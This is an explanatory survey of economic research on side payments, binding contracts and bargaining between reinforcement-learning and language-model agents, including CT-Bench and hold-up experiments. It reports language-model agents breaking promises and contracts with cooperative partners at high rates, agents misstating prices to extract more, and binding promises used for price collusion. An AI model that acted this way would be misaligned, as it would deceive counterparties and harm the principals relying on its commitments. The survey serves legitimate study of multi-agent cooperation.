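A can also exaggerate its smallest acceptable payment through its choices. BELGIC gives A that payment plus the margin, so nearly all the gain from the deal goes to B. Suppose A refuses every offer below 4.9 for sending 2 units and every offer below 8 for sending 1. B will conclude that these are the true prices. Buying 2 units for 4.9 leaves B with −9.9, slightly better than the −10 it gets with no deal, so it buys. A then receives 14.9 per round instead of about 12. Holding out lowers A's payoff only during the search, which takes up a smaller share of the game as T grows.

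Scheid and colleagues exclude this by assumption. They require that over any stretch of *t* rounds with fixed prices, A's regret is very likely to stay below C*t*^κ, for some κ less than 1. UCB satisfies this with κ = 1/2. B must also know upper limits for C and κ. A's regret is measured against the offers B actually makes, so turning down 4 for something that costs A 2 counts as a mistake, even if it leads B to offer 4.9 later. An agent can therefore have "no regret" in this sense without acting in its long-term interest. UCB meets the requirement because it treats B's offers as part of the environment. An agent that understood why B was making them might do better by violating the requirement, so the theorem seems safer to apply to simple learners than to sophisticated ones.

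If A holds out for a price of 4.9, the agents still reach 2 units and a joint surplus of 5, and only the division changes. But A does not know B's losses, so it may insist on more than 5. B then stops buying, and the joint surplus falls back to 2.

In *Learning to Lead*, Wu, Zhong and Yang (2025) study an agent that plans ahead and may mislead the payer, who sees only its own rewards and the agent's reports about its private situation. The payer waits before using what it has learned, so a lie benefits the agent only later. They assume that the agent discounts future rewards, so it behaves almost as if it cared only about the present round. They prove that the payer's regret is of order √T, up to logarithmic factors.

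The more patient the agent is, the longer the delay must be. If A discounts each round by 5%, an extra 2.9 per round forever, starting 100 rounds from now, is worth only about 0.34 to it today. It would lose 2 today by refusing an offer of 4, so it would accept. If A discounts each round by only 0.01%, the same gain is worth almost 29,000. Software agents that play many rounds a second may well be that patient, and a payer facing them would have to wait much longer.

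The assumption also excludes some simple learners, such as the greedy learner in Liu and Ratliff's *Principal-Agent Bandit Games with Self-Interested and Exploratory Learning Agents* (2024). This learner always takes the action with the highest average reward so far plus any payment, and never explores. If its first try at a good action happens to go badly, it may never try that action again, and its regret then grows in proportion to time. Liu and Ratliff designed payment schemes for such agents that give the principal, the side that pays, regret of order √T, or T^(2/3) if the agent sometimes explores at random. However, they measure this regret against the best the principal could do given the agent's current estimates. Those estimates may be wrong, so low regret for the principal need not mean a low joint loss.

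### Changing conditions and more than two agents

In the two-agent model, actions in one round do not affect the conditions in later rounds, so the model cannot represent traffic that gradually wears out a server. *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning* (Helou, 2026) extends the two-phase scheme to settings where actions do have such effects. The payer then needs a price for each action in each condition, based on what the agent gives up over the long run. The proof assumes that the agent keeps returning to every condition often enough for the payer to learn those prices.

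Helou's simulation tests a simpler idea, a flat subsidy. An agent can reach its goal by a fast route that pollutes heavily, a slower one that pollutes less, or a detour that reduces existing pollution. Subsidizing the detour, with the amount set in advance to cover its cost to the agent, raised average joint surplus and lowered pollution. This shows that even a crude payment can help, but the payer did not have to discover the right amount, which is the hard part in BELGIC.

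The 2025 paper by Scheid and colleagues extends the result to many agents arranged in a tree. Each agent's reward depends on its own action and those of the agents directly below it, and it can pay those agents to change what they do. An agent that accepts a payment may in turn pay the ones below it, as when a contractor hires subcontractors. Scheid and colleagues prove that if all the agents use a variant of BELGIC, payments between neighbours are enough to move the whole tree towards its joint optimum without a central planner.

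Agents higher in the tree learn more slowly, because each has to wait until those below it respond reliably. The regret bound for an agent at level *d*, counting from the bottom, is of order T^(1 − 1/(2*d*²)). Halving the bound on average regret takes about 256 times as many rounds at level 2 and about 262,000 times as many at level 3. The proof also requires a minimum number of rounds, which grows with the size of the tree. For the simulated tree, with 13 agents on three levels and 5 actions each, the minimum is roughly 10³³ rounds. The proof again assumes that no agent manipulates the others.

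A tree also can't represent the most familiar kind of externality, in which agents all affect one another. If twenty agents share a server and slow one another down, each affects the other nineteen, so they can't be sorted into payers and payees one level apart.

The agents may also change from round to round. *Learning to Incentivize in Repeated Principal-Agent Problems with Adversarial Agent Arrivals* (2025) considers one payer that faces a sequence of agents in the least favourable order. No algorithm can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than the number of rounds, T, if the agents respond greedily, the payer can reward only one action at a time, and it knows nothing in advance about how they respond. The payer can do much better if it knows how each type of agent responds, even without knowing which type will come next. It can also keep its regret to order T^(2/3) if the agents'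 responses change only gradually with the payment. A server open to anyone's agent is closer to this situation than to a fixed pair of agents with millions of rounds to learn each other's prices.

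## Binding contracts that transfer reward between agents

In the model of Scheid and colleagues, B pays for one action at a time and has to discover A's price by trial and error. The agents could instead agree before the game starts on a rule for who pays whom in every situation. Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022) introduced such contracts for agents trained by reinforcement learning in *Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL*.

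One agent proposes a contract, and any other agent may veto it. If nobody does, it binds all of them for the whole game. The contract gives each agent i a transfer θᵢ(*s*, *a*) that depends on the state of the environment, *s*, and on the actions of all the agents, *a*. The transfers always sum to zero:

Σᵢ θᵢ(*s*, *a*) = 0

Agent i then receives its usual reward plus the transfer θᵢ, which may be negative. Because a contract only moves reward between agents, it can raise the joint surplus only by changing what they do. The simulation carries out the transfers automatically, so no agent can sign a contract and then withhold the reward it owes.

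### A contract in the Prisoner's Dilemma

In a social dilemma, each party's best choice for itself leaves all of them worse off than they could be. The standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two agents each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Christoffersen and colleagues add a contract that transfers 1.5 units of reward from a defector to the other agent. Each pair of numbers below gives agent 1's payoff and then agent 2's.

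| Actions | Without the contract | With the contract |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | −1, −1 | −1, −1 |
| Only agent 1 cooperates | −3, 0 | −1.5, −1.5 |
| Only agent 2 cooperates | 0, −3 | −1.5, −1.5 |
| Both defect | −2, −2 | −2, −2 |

Without the contract, an agent gains 1 by defecting, whatever the other does, so both defect and each gets −2. The contract changes that gain to a loss of 0.5, again whatever the other does, so both cooperate and each gets −1. Both agents therefore do better by signing. Any fine above 1 would work as well, and since neither agent defects, neither incurs it.

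Gifting is a simpler idea, in which an agent may give another agent some of its reward whenever it likes. This does not change the equilibrium here. A gift reduces the giver's reward by the full amount whatever the other agent does, so a selfish agent gives nothing, and each agent still does better by defecting. In a longer game, an agent might use gifts to reward earlier cooperation, but only if it expected to gain from later rounds. A contract works even in a single round because the agents commit to the transfer before they act.

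### Why every equilibrium is efficient

A set of strategies is a Nash equilibrium if no agent can do better by changing its own strategy while the others keep theirs. It is subgame-perfect if this also holds from every later point in the game, including points the agents do not expect to reach, such as the moment after a veto. Christoffersen and colleagues prove that with contracts, every subgame-perfect equilibrium maximises the joint surplus if all agents can observe everything relevant and the set of possible contracts is rich enough.

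1. For any jointly best course of action, some contract makes it each agent's own best course. An agent that departs from it pays the others more than it could gain.
2. The proposer can adjust the transfers so that each of the other agents gets what it would get after a veto, or a tiny amount more. They then have no reason to refuse.
3. The proposer keeps the rest, which is the joint surplus minus the others' payoffs after a veto. Those payoffs do not depend on the proposal, so the proposer does best when the joint surplus is as large as possible.
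4. If the agents were in an equilibrium with a smaller joint surplus, the proposer could gain by proposing a better contract, so it would not be an equilibrium after all.

Step 1 needs full observation, because a contract cannot impose a fine for an action that nobody sees. Step 3 also needs a veto to have the same consequences whichever proposal it blocks. If the other agents could respond to an unwelcome proposal by switching to an equilibrium that is bad for the proposer, that threat might deter the proposer from proposing anything.

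The theorem does not imply that the agents share the gain equally. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, agent 1 could propose the same fine plus a fixed payment of 1 from agent 2. Cooperation would still be each agent's best choice, but agent 1 would get 0 and agent 2 would get −2, no more than it would get by refusing. The proposer would capture the whole gain of 2.

The same holds on the shared server, where the agent that makes the offer can set the payment at the end of the range that favors it. The entitlement determines what each agent gets without a deal, and the right to propose determines who gets the gain from making one. The designer of a contracting system for agents that serve different people would have to allocate both the entitlement and the right to propose.

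### Training agents to use contracts

An equilibrium is of little use if learning agents cannot find it. Christoffersen and colleagues tested contracts in five games, with groups of 2, 4 and 8 agents in the games that allow more than two:

- the Prisoner's Dilemma;
- Public Goods, in which each agent decides how much to contribute to a pool that benefits everyone;
- Harvest, in which agents pick apples that grow back more slowly where few are left;
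- Cleanup, in which apples grow only if somebody cleans a river, and cleaning earns nothing;
- Emergency Merge, in which cars can let an ambulance go ahead where lanes merge.

Agents that learn to propose contracts and play the game at the same time may learn to reject useful contracts. Early in training they do not yet know how to act under such a contract, so signing it brings no benefit, and they may never discover what it could have done. A two-phase method called MOCA (Multi-Objective Contract Augmentation Learning) addresses this problem. In the first phase, the agents play under randomly chosen contracts and learn how to act under each. In the second, their behaviour within the game stays fixed while they learn which contracts to propose and accept.

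Christoffersen and colleagues compared MOCA with agents trained separately on their own rewards, agents that could give gifts, agents that learned contracts without the two phases, and a single controller trained to maximise the total reward. MOCA generally did well on total reward, except in Public Goods with many agents and in Harvest with two. Two agents put less pressure on the apples in Harvest, so there may have been less for a contract to correct.

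These tests are easier than the theorem's setting in one respect, because the researchers had already identified the externality. They chose the form of each contract, such as a charge for picking apples where few remain, and the agents only had to settle on the amount. In the extended journal version, Haupt, Christoffersen and colleagues (2024) proved that richer sets of contracts lead to higher joint surplus, even when agents observe only part of the environment. But a richer set takes longer to explore, so a designer has to balance the quality of the best available contract against the chance that the agents will find it.

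A planner can also search for the contract on the agents' behalf. *Algorithmic Contract Design with Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Molina Concha, Park and colleagues, 2026) studied a version of Cleanup with five harvesters. The planner could recruit up to five cleaners and reward them from a tax on the harvesters' rewards. Testing a contract meant training all the agents under it, so the planner used a statistical model of earlier results to choose which contract to try next. Each run had 20 trials.

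Under the best contract, which set a tax of 4%, all five cleaners joined. Each harvester's return rose from 30.27 to 49.96, while a cleaner got 0.28, just above the required minimum of zero. Here too, the side that did not set the terms received almost nothing. The comparison overstates the contract's own effect, since the version without it had five fewer agents to do the work.

Language models could use a much larger set of contracts because they can write their own terms. Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026), in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, tested contracts ranging from code to ordinary prose and found that they can improve on simple trading. However, *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) reports that current models leave out useful contingencies and break contracts when they benefit from doing so, and that it remains unclear how to train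 them to do better.

### When more than one agent can make offers

The theorem assumes that only one agent can propose contracts. Christoffersen and colleagues show that with two or more proposers, equilibria can be inefficient. Jackson and Wilkie had already found a closely related problem in *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms* (2000, published in a journal in 2005). In their model, players simultaneously promise each other payments that depend on everyone's actions, and then play the game. The promises are binding, making them costs nothing, and all players know all the payoffs. The outcome can still be inefficient, although Coase's reasoning seems to imply efficiency under these conditions.

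In their example, each of two players can pay 5 to provide one unit of a good that benefits both. The first unit is worth 4 to each player, and the second is worth 3 more. Each player does better by not contributing, whatever the other does, but both are better off if both contribute than if neither does.

| Who contributes | No offers | Each offers 2 | Player 1 changes its offer |
|---|---|---|---|
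| Both | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 1.8, 2.2 |
| Only player 1 | −1, 4 | 1, 2 | −0.1, 3.1 |
| Only player 2 | 4, −1 | 2, 1 | 2.9, 0.1 |
| Neither | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

If each player promises the other 2 for contributing, both are willing to contribute and the joint surplus is 4. But player 1 can do better by promising player 2 a payment of 1.1 for every contribution either of them makes. Player 1 would then have to give back 1.1 of the 2 it earns by contributing, and the remaining 0.9 is too little to make contributing worthwhile. The promise therefore commits player 1, in effect, not to contribute.

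Player 2 now faces a choice between one unit and none. Contributing alone would leave it 1 worse off before the transfer, so the promised 1.1 is enough to persuade it to contribute. Player 1 ends up with 2.9 instead of 2, but the joint surplus falls to 3. Player 2 has the same incentive to deviate, so the efficient pair of offers is not an equilibrium. The only equilibria are inefficient ones in which the players choose their offers at random.

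Jackson and Wilkie trace the failure to a player's "solo payoff", the most it could secure if it alone could make offers. With two players, an outcome can last only if each gets at least its solo payoff. In this example both solo payoffs are 3, and no outcome gives the players a total of 6.

Whether one-sided promises can achieve cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma depends on the size of the payoffs, not just their order. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of ways to get language models to cooperate, overstates Jackson and Wilkie's result by summarising it as showing that such promises cannot achieve cooperation in that game. In the version with the 1.5 fine, a lone proposer could pay the other agent just over 1 to cooperate and then defect itself, but its payoff would be about −1, no better than the −1 it gets from mutual cooperation. Cooperation also passes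 Jackson and Wilkie's full test, which takes account of the transfers needed to sustain it.

Jackson and Wilkie find that the efficient outcome can also be an equilibrium in the kind of case Coase considered, where only one side's action affects the other, as with A and B on the server. This holds even though both may make offers. Problems arise when each player's action affects the other, because each then wants to pay the other to hold back without holding back itself.

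Efficient outcomes become easier to support with three or more players. A player can commit itself to an action by promising a large sum *M* to each of the others if it does anything else. In a two-player game, the other player can cancel this commitment by promising *M* back. With three players, one of the others would have to promise 2*M* to cancel it while receiving only *M*, which costs too much. A neutral third party with no stake in the game can serve the same purpose for two players. But every equilibrium of the original game also survives, including the bad ones. Jackson and Wilkie also note that players acting as a group could still undo a commitment.

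Binding promises could also help price-setting agents collude. Jackson and Wilkie show that two firms competing on price can use such promises to sustain a monopoly price. Each firm commits to pay its rival half the monopoly profit if it undercuts that price.

### Small steps and binding mediators

Unlimited promises can even prevent an efficient outcome that the players would have reached without them. *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) gives an example based on Chicken, a game in which two drivers head towards each other and each either swerves or goes straight. If only player 1 swerves, player 1 gets 1 and player 2 gets 2, which is the highest total available. If only player 2 swerves, player 1 gets 2 and player 2 gets 0. Each gets 0 if both swerve and −10 if they crash.

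Player 1 can promise player 2 a payment of 20 if player 1 swerves and player 2 goes straight. If player 2 goes straight, swerving would then be worse for player 1 than crashing, so player 1 goes straight whatever player 2 does, and player 2 has to swerve. Player 1 gains 1 and never has to make the payment, but the joint surplus drops from 3 to 2.

One remedy is to let each player cancel all the promises before play begins. Geffner and colleagues consider this unrealistic because it lets one player void other people's binding contracts. They propose instead that players make small, capped promises over several rounds, which continue only while everyone agrees. In one of their games, the players get 0 each without a deal, while the best joint outcome gives player 1 a payoff of 10 and player 2 a loss of 3. Player 1 promises 1 more in each of six rounds, which brings the payoffs to 4 and 3. If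 either player deviates, the other ends the rounds and both get 0. The cap keeps this threat credible because no single promise is large enough to change that outcome.

Geffner and colleagues prove that for nearly all finite games, this process can support any division of the maximum joint surplus that leaves every player better off than in the original equilibrium. This guarantee is weaker than the one for a single proposer because it establishes only that an efficient equilibrium exists. Christoffersen and colleagues rule out all inefficient equilibria by deciding in advance who may propose.

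*Equilibrium with Internal Transfers* (Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar, 2026) instead restricts the form of the payments. Agent i promises to pay agent j only if j sticks to a prescribed strategy, and the payment never exceeds the most i could lose if j departed from it. The scheme applies to games whose payoffs are sums of effects between pairs of agents. Twenty agents slowing one another down on a server could be such a game if the delays add up, and the tree of Scheid and colleagues cannot represent that case. The agents do not need to know one another's payoffs, and Liu and colleagues give a rule for learning both the payments and the strategies.

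This notion of stability is weak because an agent that cannot gain by changing only its promises or only its action may still gain by changing both, as player 1 did in Jackson and Wilkie's example. To prevent this, Liu and colleagues add a mediator that offers each agent a binding package of payments and a prescribed strategy, which the agent must accept or decline as a whole. The joint optimum can then be a full equilibrium in any finite game. But agents that accept no longer choose their own actions, and the mediator must know which actions are jointly best to prescribe them.

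## How language-model agents bargain in experiments

Language-model agents can negotiate in words, so they don't need BELGIC's long price search or a contract form that researchers chose in advance. Wyse and colleagues built CT-Bench to test whether such agents reach good deals. It is a board game in which at least one of two agents often needs the other's help.

### Trading chips on a board

The board is a 4 by 4 grid of squares, most of them red or blue. Both agents start in one corner and try to reach the opposite one, using up a chip of the square's colour for each move. Agent Red has 14 red chips, agent Blue has 14 blue ones, and each also has 2 green chips for the neutral corners. An agent that reaches the goal scores 20 points plus 5 for every chip it has left, and one that doesn't scores nothing. The shortest route takes six moves, so an agent that uses its own chip for every move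 scores at most 70, and the highest joint reward is 140.

Both agents could finish alone on 20 of the 80 boards, and neither could on another 20. On the remaining 40, the asymmetric boards, Red could finish alone but Blue could not. Each of six models played against a copy of itself, usually once per board, and was told to maximise its own score. The models included GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two Llama models, all much weaker than the strongest models of late 2026.

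In the main version of the game, the agents promise to pay for some of each other's later moves, but nothing forces them to do so. They failed to honour 32% of these promises on average, with rates ranging from 1% for Haiku to 94% for the smaller Qwen model. Wyse and colleagues then let the agents negotiate one of three kinds of contract before the first move:

- Coded tile contract: the agents agree on who will pay for which squares, and another model turns the terms into code. Once both accept the code, software transfers the chips automatically. An agent that cannot supply a promised chip scores zero.
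- Natural-language tile contract: the agents negotiate the same kind of terms, but their conversation serves as the contract. A judge model rereads it at every move and decides whether it covers that move.
- Points contract: each agent may promise the other up to 20 of its own points if it reaches the goal, and software deducts them at the end.

Wyse and colleagues also ran a version in which the agents swap chips immediately. In the table, "both gain" is the share of asymmetric boards on which each agent scored more than it could have alone.

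| Contract | Share of maximum joint reward, with promises | Both gain, with promises | Share of maximum joint reward, with swaps | Both gain, with swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.77 | 0% | 0.81 | 20% |
| Natural-language tile | 0.75 | 9% | 0.73 | 13% |
| Points | 0.78 | 10% | 0.82 | 26% |
| Coded tile | 0.89 | 6% | 0.84 | 17% |

Coded contracts raised the joint reward from 0.77 to 0.89 of the maximum when the agents otherwise relied on promises, but only from 0.81 to 0.84 when the agents could swap chips. An immediate swap involves no promise that an agent could break, so much of the contracts' value seems to come from making promises binding.

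Natural-language contracts could do harm. On the boards where neither agent could finish alone, both finished 61% of the time without a contract, 79% with a coded contract and only 46% with a natural-language one. The judge made only 3 errors in 1,155 approved moves, so its misreadings do not explain the lower rate. Each agent needed help with 2 squares, but both kinds of tile contract covered only about 1.3 per agent, so the agents still had to arrange more help during the game. Under natural-language contracts, they proposed 1.4 further arrangements per game, compared with 3.0 under coded contracts, and often cited the contract as a reason not to trade.

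### Who gained from the contracts

On the asymmetric boards, coded contracts raised Blue's average reward by 68% but made no significant difference to Red's. The scoring helps explain why. If Blue needs one red chip and each agent pays for one of the other's moves, both score 70. Blue would have scored 0 without the trade, but Red could have scored 70 alone, so only Blue gains. In 49% of cases, the coded contracts on these boards gave each side the same number of squares. To gain, Red would have had to find a route over more blue squares and persuade Blue to pay for more moves than Red paid for.

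*LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (2026) cites earlier tests in which models negotiating against people also made concessions where a human would have held out.

A points contract comes closest to a Coasean side payment. If Red gives Blue the chip without payment, Red scores 65 and Blue scores 75. Red loses 5 points by helping, so any payment from Blue of more than 5 points, up to the limit of 20, makes both better off than without a deal. Yet points contracts left the joint reward almost unchanged, at 0.78.

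The points contracts were also very unequal. On 39% of asymmetric boards, and 74% for the Qwen models, only one side was to receive any points. This is not in itself a failure, since the example calls for a one-way transfer from Blue to Red. But the transfers had little effect. A points contract gives Red a reason to help but does not commit it to handing over a chip. When one agent controlled the squares next to the goal, points contracts reduced its rate of broken promises only from 30% to 21%.

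Position and information also affected the division. Red always opened the negotiation, and it secured about 60% of the promised points even on boards where it had no other advantage. In a separate test on asymmetric boards with GPT-4.1, Red negotiated a net gain of 12.9 points when the agents could see each other's chips and best routes, and 5.1 when they could not.

### Contracts without automatic enforcement

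Software enforces the contracts in CT-Bench, but *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* describes a test in which each agent decides whether to honor its contract. A customer and a supplier negotiate a catering contract and carry it out over several weeks, while prices change at random, food spoils and deliveries go missing. In one highly uncertain setting, only 3 of 9 pairs of models negotiated contracts that benefited both sides, and a simple rule for making concessions did better than the models.

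Agents broke their contracts with cooperative partners in 16% to 90% of games, even when the terms were easy to meet. Instructions or incentives to keep their contracts reduced this to between 2.8% and 13.1%, but also considerably reduced the agents' own payoffs. A principal therefore has a reason to leave out such an instruction unless the other side can check for it.

### Side payments in simpler games

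Agents did much better in *CoopEval*, where Tewolde and colleagues tested binding payments in four social dilemmas. Each agent proposes a contract that attaches payments to particular actions. The agents vote on the proposals, and the winning one takes effect if they all accept it. Every agent knows all the payoffs, and each game has only two or three players. Six models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, played in every combination. They were newer than most of the models in CT-Bench but behind the best of late 2026.

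Payoffs were scaled so that 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The agents averaged 0.07 without any help, 0.59 when they played the same partner repeatedly, 0.70 when they could hand their decisions to a mediator with a published plan, and 0.80 with contracts. Once a contract had won the vote, the agents usually accepted it and had little trouble working out what to do.

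Some agents again gained more than others. Gemini 3 Flash, run without step-by-step reasoning, averaged 1.14, more than it would have earned under universal cooperation, because other agents paid it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.56, and Tewolde and colleagues thought it was sometimes too generous. When they simulated principals gradually switching to the models that earned most, the average under contracts rose to almost exactly 1. Without contracts or another such mechanism, the same switching lowered the average from 0.07 to 0.02.

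This is good evidence that language models can use Coasean payments when the payoffs are known and someone enforces the deal. It cannot show how much of the improvement over CT-Bench comes from better models, because the games are also far simpler.

### Investing before the price is settled

A bargain can also come too late. Suppose a supplier can spend $8,000 to adapt a product for one customer. The adaptation raises the product's value to that customer from $10,000 to $22,000 but is of no use to anyone else. It would increase the joint surplus from $10,000 to $14,000. But once the supplier has spent the money, the customer can offer only $1,000 for the product, and the supplier is better off accepting than getting nothing. A supplier that expects this will not adapt the product. Economists call this the hold-up problem. It involves a positive externality, because the supplier pays for an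 improvement that benefits the customer.

Agreeing on a payment for adapting the product could solve the problem, but the example assumes that no court can verify whether the supplier adapted it. The two sides can still agree on an option, which gives the buyer the right to buy at a fixed price. In *Does a Renegotiable Option Protect Investment Between LLM Agents?*, Yao, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested several such arrangements with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, which are much closer to the current frontier than the models in CT-Bench. They ran 288 games for each arrangement, set in businesses such as water treatment. The human figures come from an earlier laboratory experiment by Hoppe and Schmitz.

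| What happens after the seller's decision | Human sellers who invested | AI sellers that invested |
|---|---|---|
| The buyer names a price | 41.5% | 0% |
| The sale goes through at $15,000 | 23.4% | 0% |
| The buyer may buy at $15,000, or there is no sale | 90.9% | 100% |
| The buyer may buy at $15,000 or offer a different price | 67.2% | 0% |

The AI agents invested in exactly the cases where game theory predicts they would. With the strict option, the buyer wants the adapted product at $15,000 but not the ordinary one, so the seller adapts it and earns $7,000. If the buyer may make another offer, the option no longer protects the seller's earnings. With an automatic sale at $15,000, the seller has no reason to adapt the product, so every AI buyer refused to sign that contract.

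Every game without an automatic sale ended in a deal, so counting agreements alone would not show that agents without a strict option gave up 4 of the 14 available.

People often invest without protection, perhaps because they expect a buyer to feel bound by a price in the contract, or a seller to reject an insulting offer. The AI agents behaved differently. When Yao and colleagues asked new buyer agents what they would pay for an adapted product, none offered more than $1,000 on the original scale. All 768 seller agents that received a low offer for an adapted product accepted it. Removing the instruction to maximise profit did not change the pattern. Across all versions, only 2 of 5,194 sellers invested where theory predicts they would not.

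When Yao and colleagues changed the option price so that investing would lower the seller's profit, 184 of 185 sellers declined to invest, so the agents were not just applying a rule such as "invest if there is a strict option". The agents could not exchange messages or haggle, and each game allowed at most one price offer. The experiment therefore shows how agents act under given terms, but not whether they could have negotiated better ones.

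### Changing who holds the entitlement

In another version, the seller named the price. Without a contract, all 192 sellers then adapted the product, asked for about its full value and got it. The joint surplus was 14 when the seller set the price and 10 when the buyer did, so who set the price affected the total as well as the split. With a renegotiable option, no seller adapted the product, even when naming the price. The buyer could still have bought an adapted product at $15,000, leaving the seller with $7,000, while an ordinary one could sell for almost $10,000.

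This result does not show that the invariance claim fails, because the power to name a price is not quite an entitlement and the agents could not make an enforceable deal about the investment. A direct test would keep the payoffs the same, allow enforceable deals and change only who holds the right. In the shared-server example, researchers would check whether the agents settle on 2 units both when A may send as much traffic as it likes and when B may forbid all traffic.

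According to *Applications of the Coase Theorem* (2020), a survey of the evidence, Elizabeth Hoffman and Matthew Spitzer ran the first explicit laboratory test of the theorem with human participants in 1982. They randomly made one or two participants "controllers", who could choose everyone's payoffs without the others' consent, and the results confirmed the theorem. Later experiments found that it also held with larger groups and with unequal or uncertain payoffs. *Bargaining in the Absence of Property Rights* (Bar-Gill and Engel, 2016) found that even removing secure rights had only a limited effect on efficiency.

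No one appears to have published an equivalent test with language models. The human results are a poor substitute because people and AI agents behaved very differently in the hold-up experiment, which involved similar bargaining.

### Bargaining with private information

Agents rarely know what a deal is worth to the other side. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, studied a seller that makes a product for 30 a unit and a buyer that can resell it for 60. Only the buyer knows whether demand will average 80 units or 40. Each unit sold adds 30 to the joint surplus, so a buyer with high demand has about twice as much surplus to share, which gives it a reason to pretend that demand is low. The agents take turns proposing a quantity and a total payment for up to ten rounds, and both get nothing if they fail to agree.

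In the 2,160 baseline negotiations, nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba played against copies of themselves. They agreed in 98.9% of cases and achieved 95.4% of the largest possible joint surplus. The three flagship models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max, averaged 98.9% of that surplus, though newer models have since overtaken them. Whether the buyer or the seller made the first offer changed the joint surplus by little more than a percentage point.

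The agents took 2.98 rounds on average to reach a deal, compared with the 1.25 that theory predicts. The game shrinks each agent's payoff every round. For example, an agent whose payoff shrinks by 10% a round keeps only 81% of it if the deal comes in the third round. After this reduction, the agents achieved 66.2% of the possible surplus, compared with 96.4% in theory. But a round between AI agents takes seconds, so the delay could matter very little in practice. Liang and Xu treat the 66.2% figure as a stress test.

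Deals that lose money for one side are a more practical worry. The three oldest or weakest models accepted such contracts in 19.2% of negotiations, despite instructions to reject them. The rate was 0.6% for the middle group and zero for the flagship models. A simple profit check before signing would catch these mistakes, though stronger models seem to need it much less.

Better models did not always get a larger share of the surplus. In Anthropic's Project Deal, which Liang and Xu describe, Claude agents traded employees' real belongings, and more capable agents sold at higher prices and bought at lower ones. The pattern was less regular across companies. When models played copies of themselves, buyers received on average 70% of the surplus with Qwen models, 50% with Gemini models and 40% with OpenAI models. Qwen3-Max was also the weakest seller against other companies' flagship models, keeping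 27% of the surplus.

When agents bargain, each principal's choice of model affects the other principal's payoff. Madmon and Tennenholtz, in *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, treat this choice as a game, using earlier bargaining results for 13 older models. If each principal chose the model best for itself, the pair would miss part of the available gains. By their calculation, a platform could raise the joint payoff by about 30% by recommending pairs of models and offering vouchers that pay out only if both principals follow the recommendation.

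Private information would matter less if agents reported it truthfully whenever that was in their interest. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, tested two models in an auction where bidding one's true value is always a best strategy. One model bid truthfully in all 30 trials, while the other bid close to its true value but matched it exactly in only 3.3% of trials. The item still always went to the bidder that valued it most, so these errors did not reduce joint surplus. However, such a small sample is weak evidence about auctions with closer bids.

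### More than two traders

The experiments described so far involve two or three agents at a time. *Will money still exist in the agentic economy?*, an essay by Imas and Rohit Krishnan, describes what happened in larger groups. Each agent starts with one good and wants another, and can take one action per round. The essay calls the models state of the art but doesn't name them.

Trade is easy between two agents but can be harder among three, because agent 1 may want agent 2's good while agent 2 wants agent 3's and agent 3 wants agent 1's. No single swap then gives both sides what they want, so someone has to accept an unwanted good and trade it on. The number of possible pairs also grows, from 1 with two agents to 66 with twelve. In the experiment, fewer than half of the attempts succeeded with 8 to 12 agents.

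A central planner helped slightly. Letting the agents issue IOUs also helped less than Imas and Krishnan had hoped. The IOUs never became a form of money, although the models could explain in conversation why money would be useful. Adding an exchange where agents could buy and sell for money raised the success rate to 100%. With 8 agents, the exchange received only 23 messages and sent 23.

Side payments already assume something like money, so the failure of barter is not a failure of Coasean bargaining as such. The failure does suggest that someone has to provide the payment system, since these agents did not create one. The exchange worked for goods that one agent can hand to another, but an agent that wants less congestion on a shared server cannot buy it from a single seller if twenty others are sending traffic.

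## Private information and large groups as obstacles to bargaining

Bargaining can fail even when agents can talk for free, write any contract they like and rely on software to enforce it. An agent usually knows its own gains and losses better than the other side does, and it can profit from misstating them. When a deal involves many parties, each may gain by letting the others pay or by refusing to sign until it gets a larger share.

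### What private information costs

The central result comes from Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*. They considered a seller and a buyer who each know only their own value for an object. With an externality, the object is the right to pollute. Suppose a polluter holds that right. Stopping would cost it *c*, and the pollution costs its victim *v*. Each number is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and each party knows only its own. The polluter should stop whenever *v* is greater than *c*, which is half the time. If it always did so, the average joint gain would be 1/6, counting the cases with no deal as zero.

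Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no bargaining scheme can achieve this if it is both voluntary and self-financing. Voluntary means that neither party, knowing its own number, expects to lose by taking part. Self-financing means that whatever the polluter receives comes from the victim. Under the best such scheme, the polluter stops only if *v* exceeds *c* by at least 1/4. A gap of size *d* between the two numbers has density 1 − *d*, so the average gain is

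∫ *d*(1 − *d*) d*d*, from 1/4 to 1, = 9/64

This is about 84% of 1/6. The table compares it with some other arrangements.

| Arrangement | When the polluter stops | Share of all cases | Average joint gain | Share of the best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both numbers are public | *v* > *c* | 50% | 1/6 | 100% |
| Best voluntary, self-financing scheme | *v* ≥ *c* + 1/4 | 28% | 9/64 | 84% |
| The victim makes one final offer | *v* ≥ 2*c* | 25% | 1/8 | 75% |
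| Fixed price of 1/2 | *c* ≤ 1/2 ≤ *v* | 25% | 1/8 | 75% |
| Broker that maximises its own profit | *v* ≥ *c* + 1/2 | 12.5% | 1/12 | 50% |

The best scheme misses 44% of the worthwhile deals but only 16% of the gain, because the deals it misses are the ones with the least to gain. The fixed price does nearly as well, and neither party has a reason to lie because nothing they say can change it. But someone has to know the range of likely values to set it. The broker does worst because it profits by restricting trade, and it keeps half of the 1/12. A platform that controls the only channel between two agents would have the same incentive.

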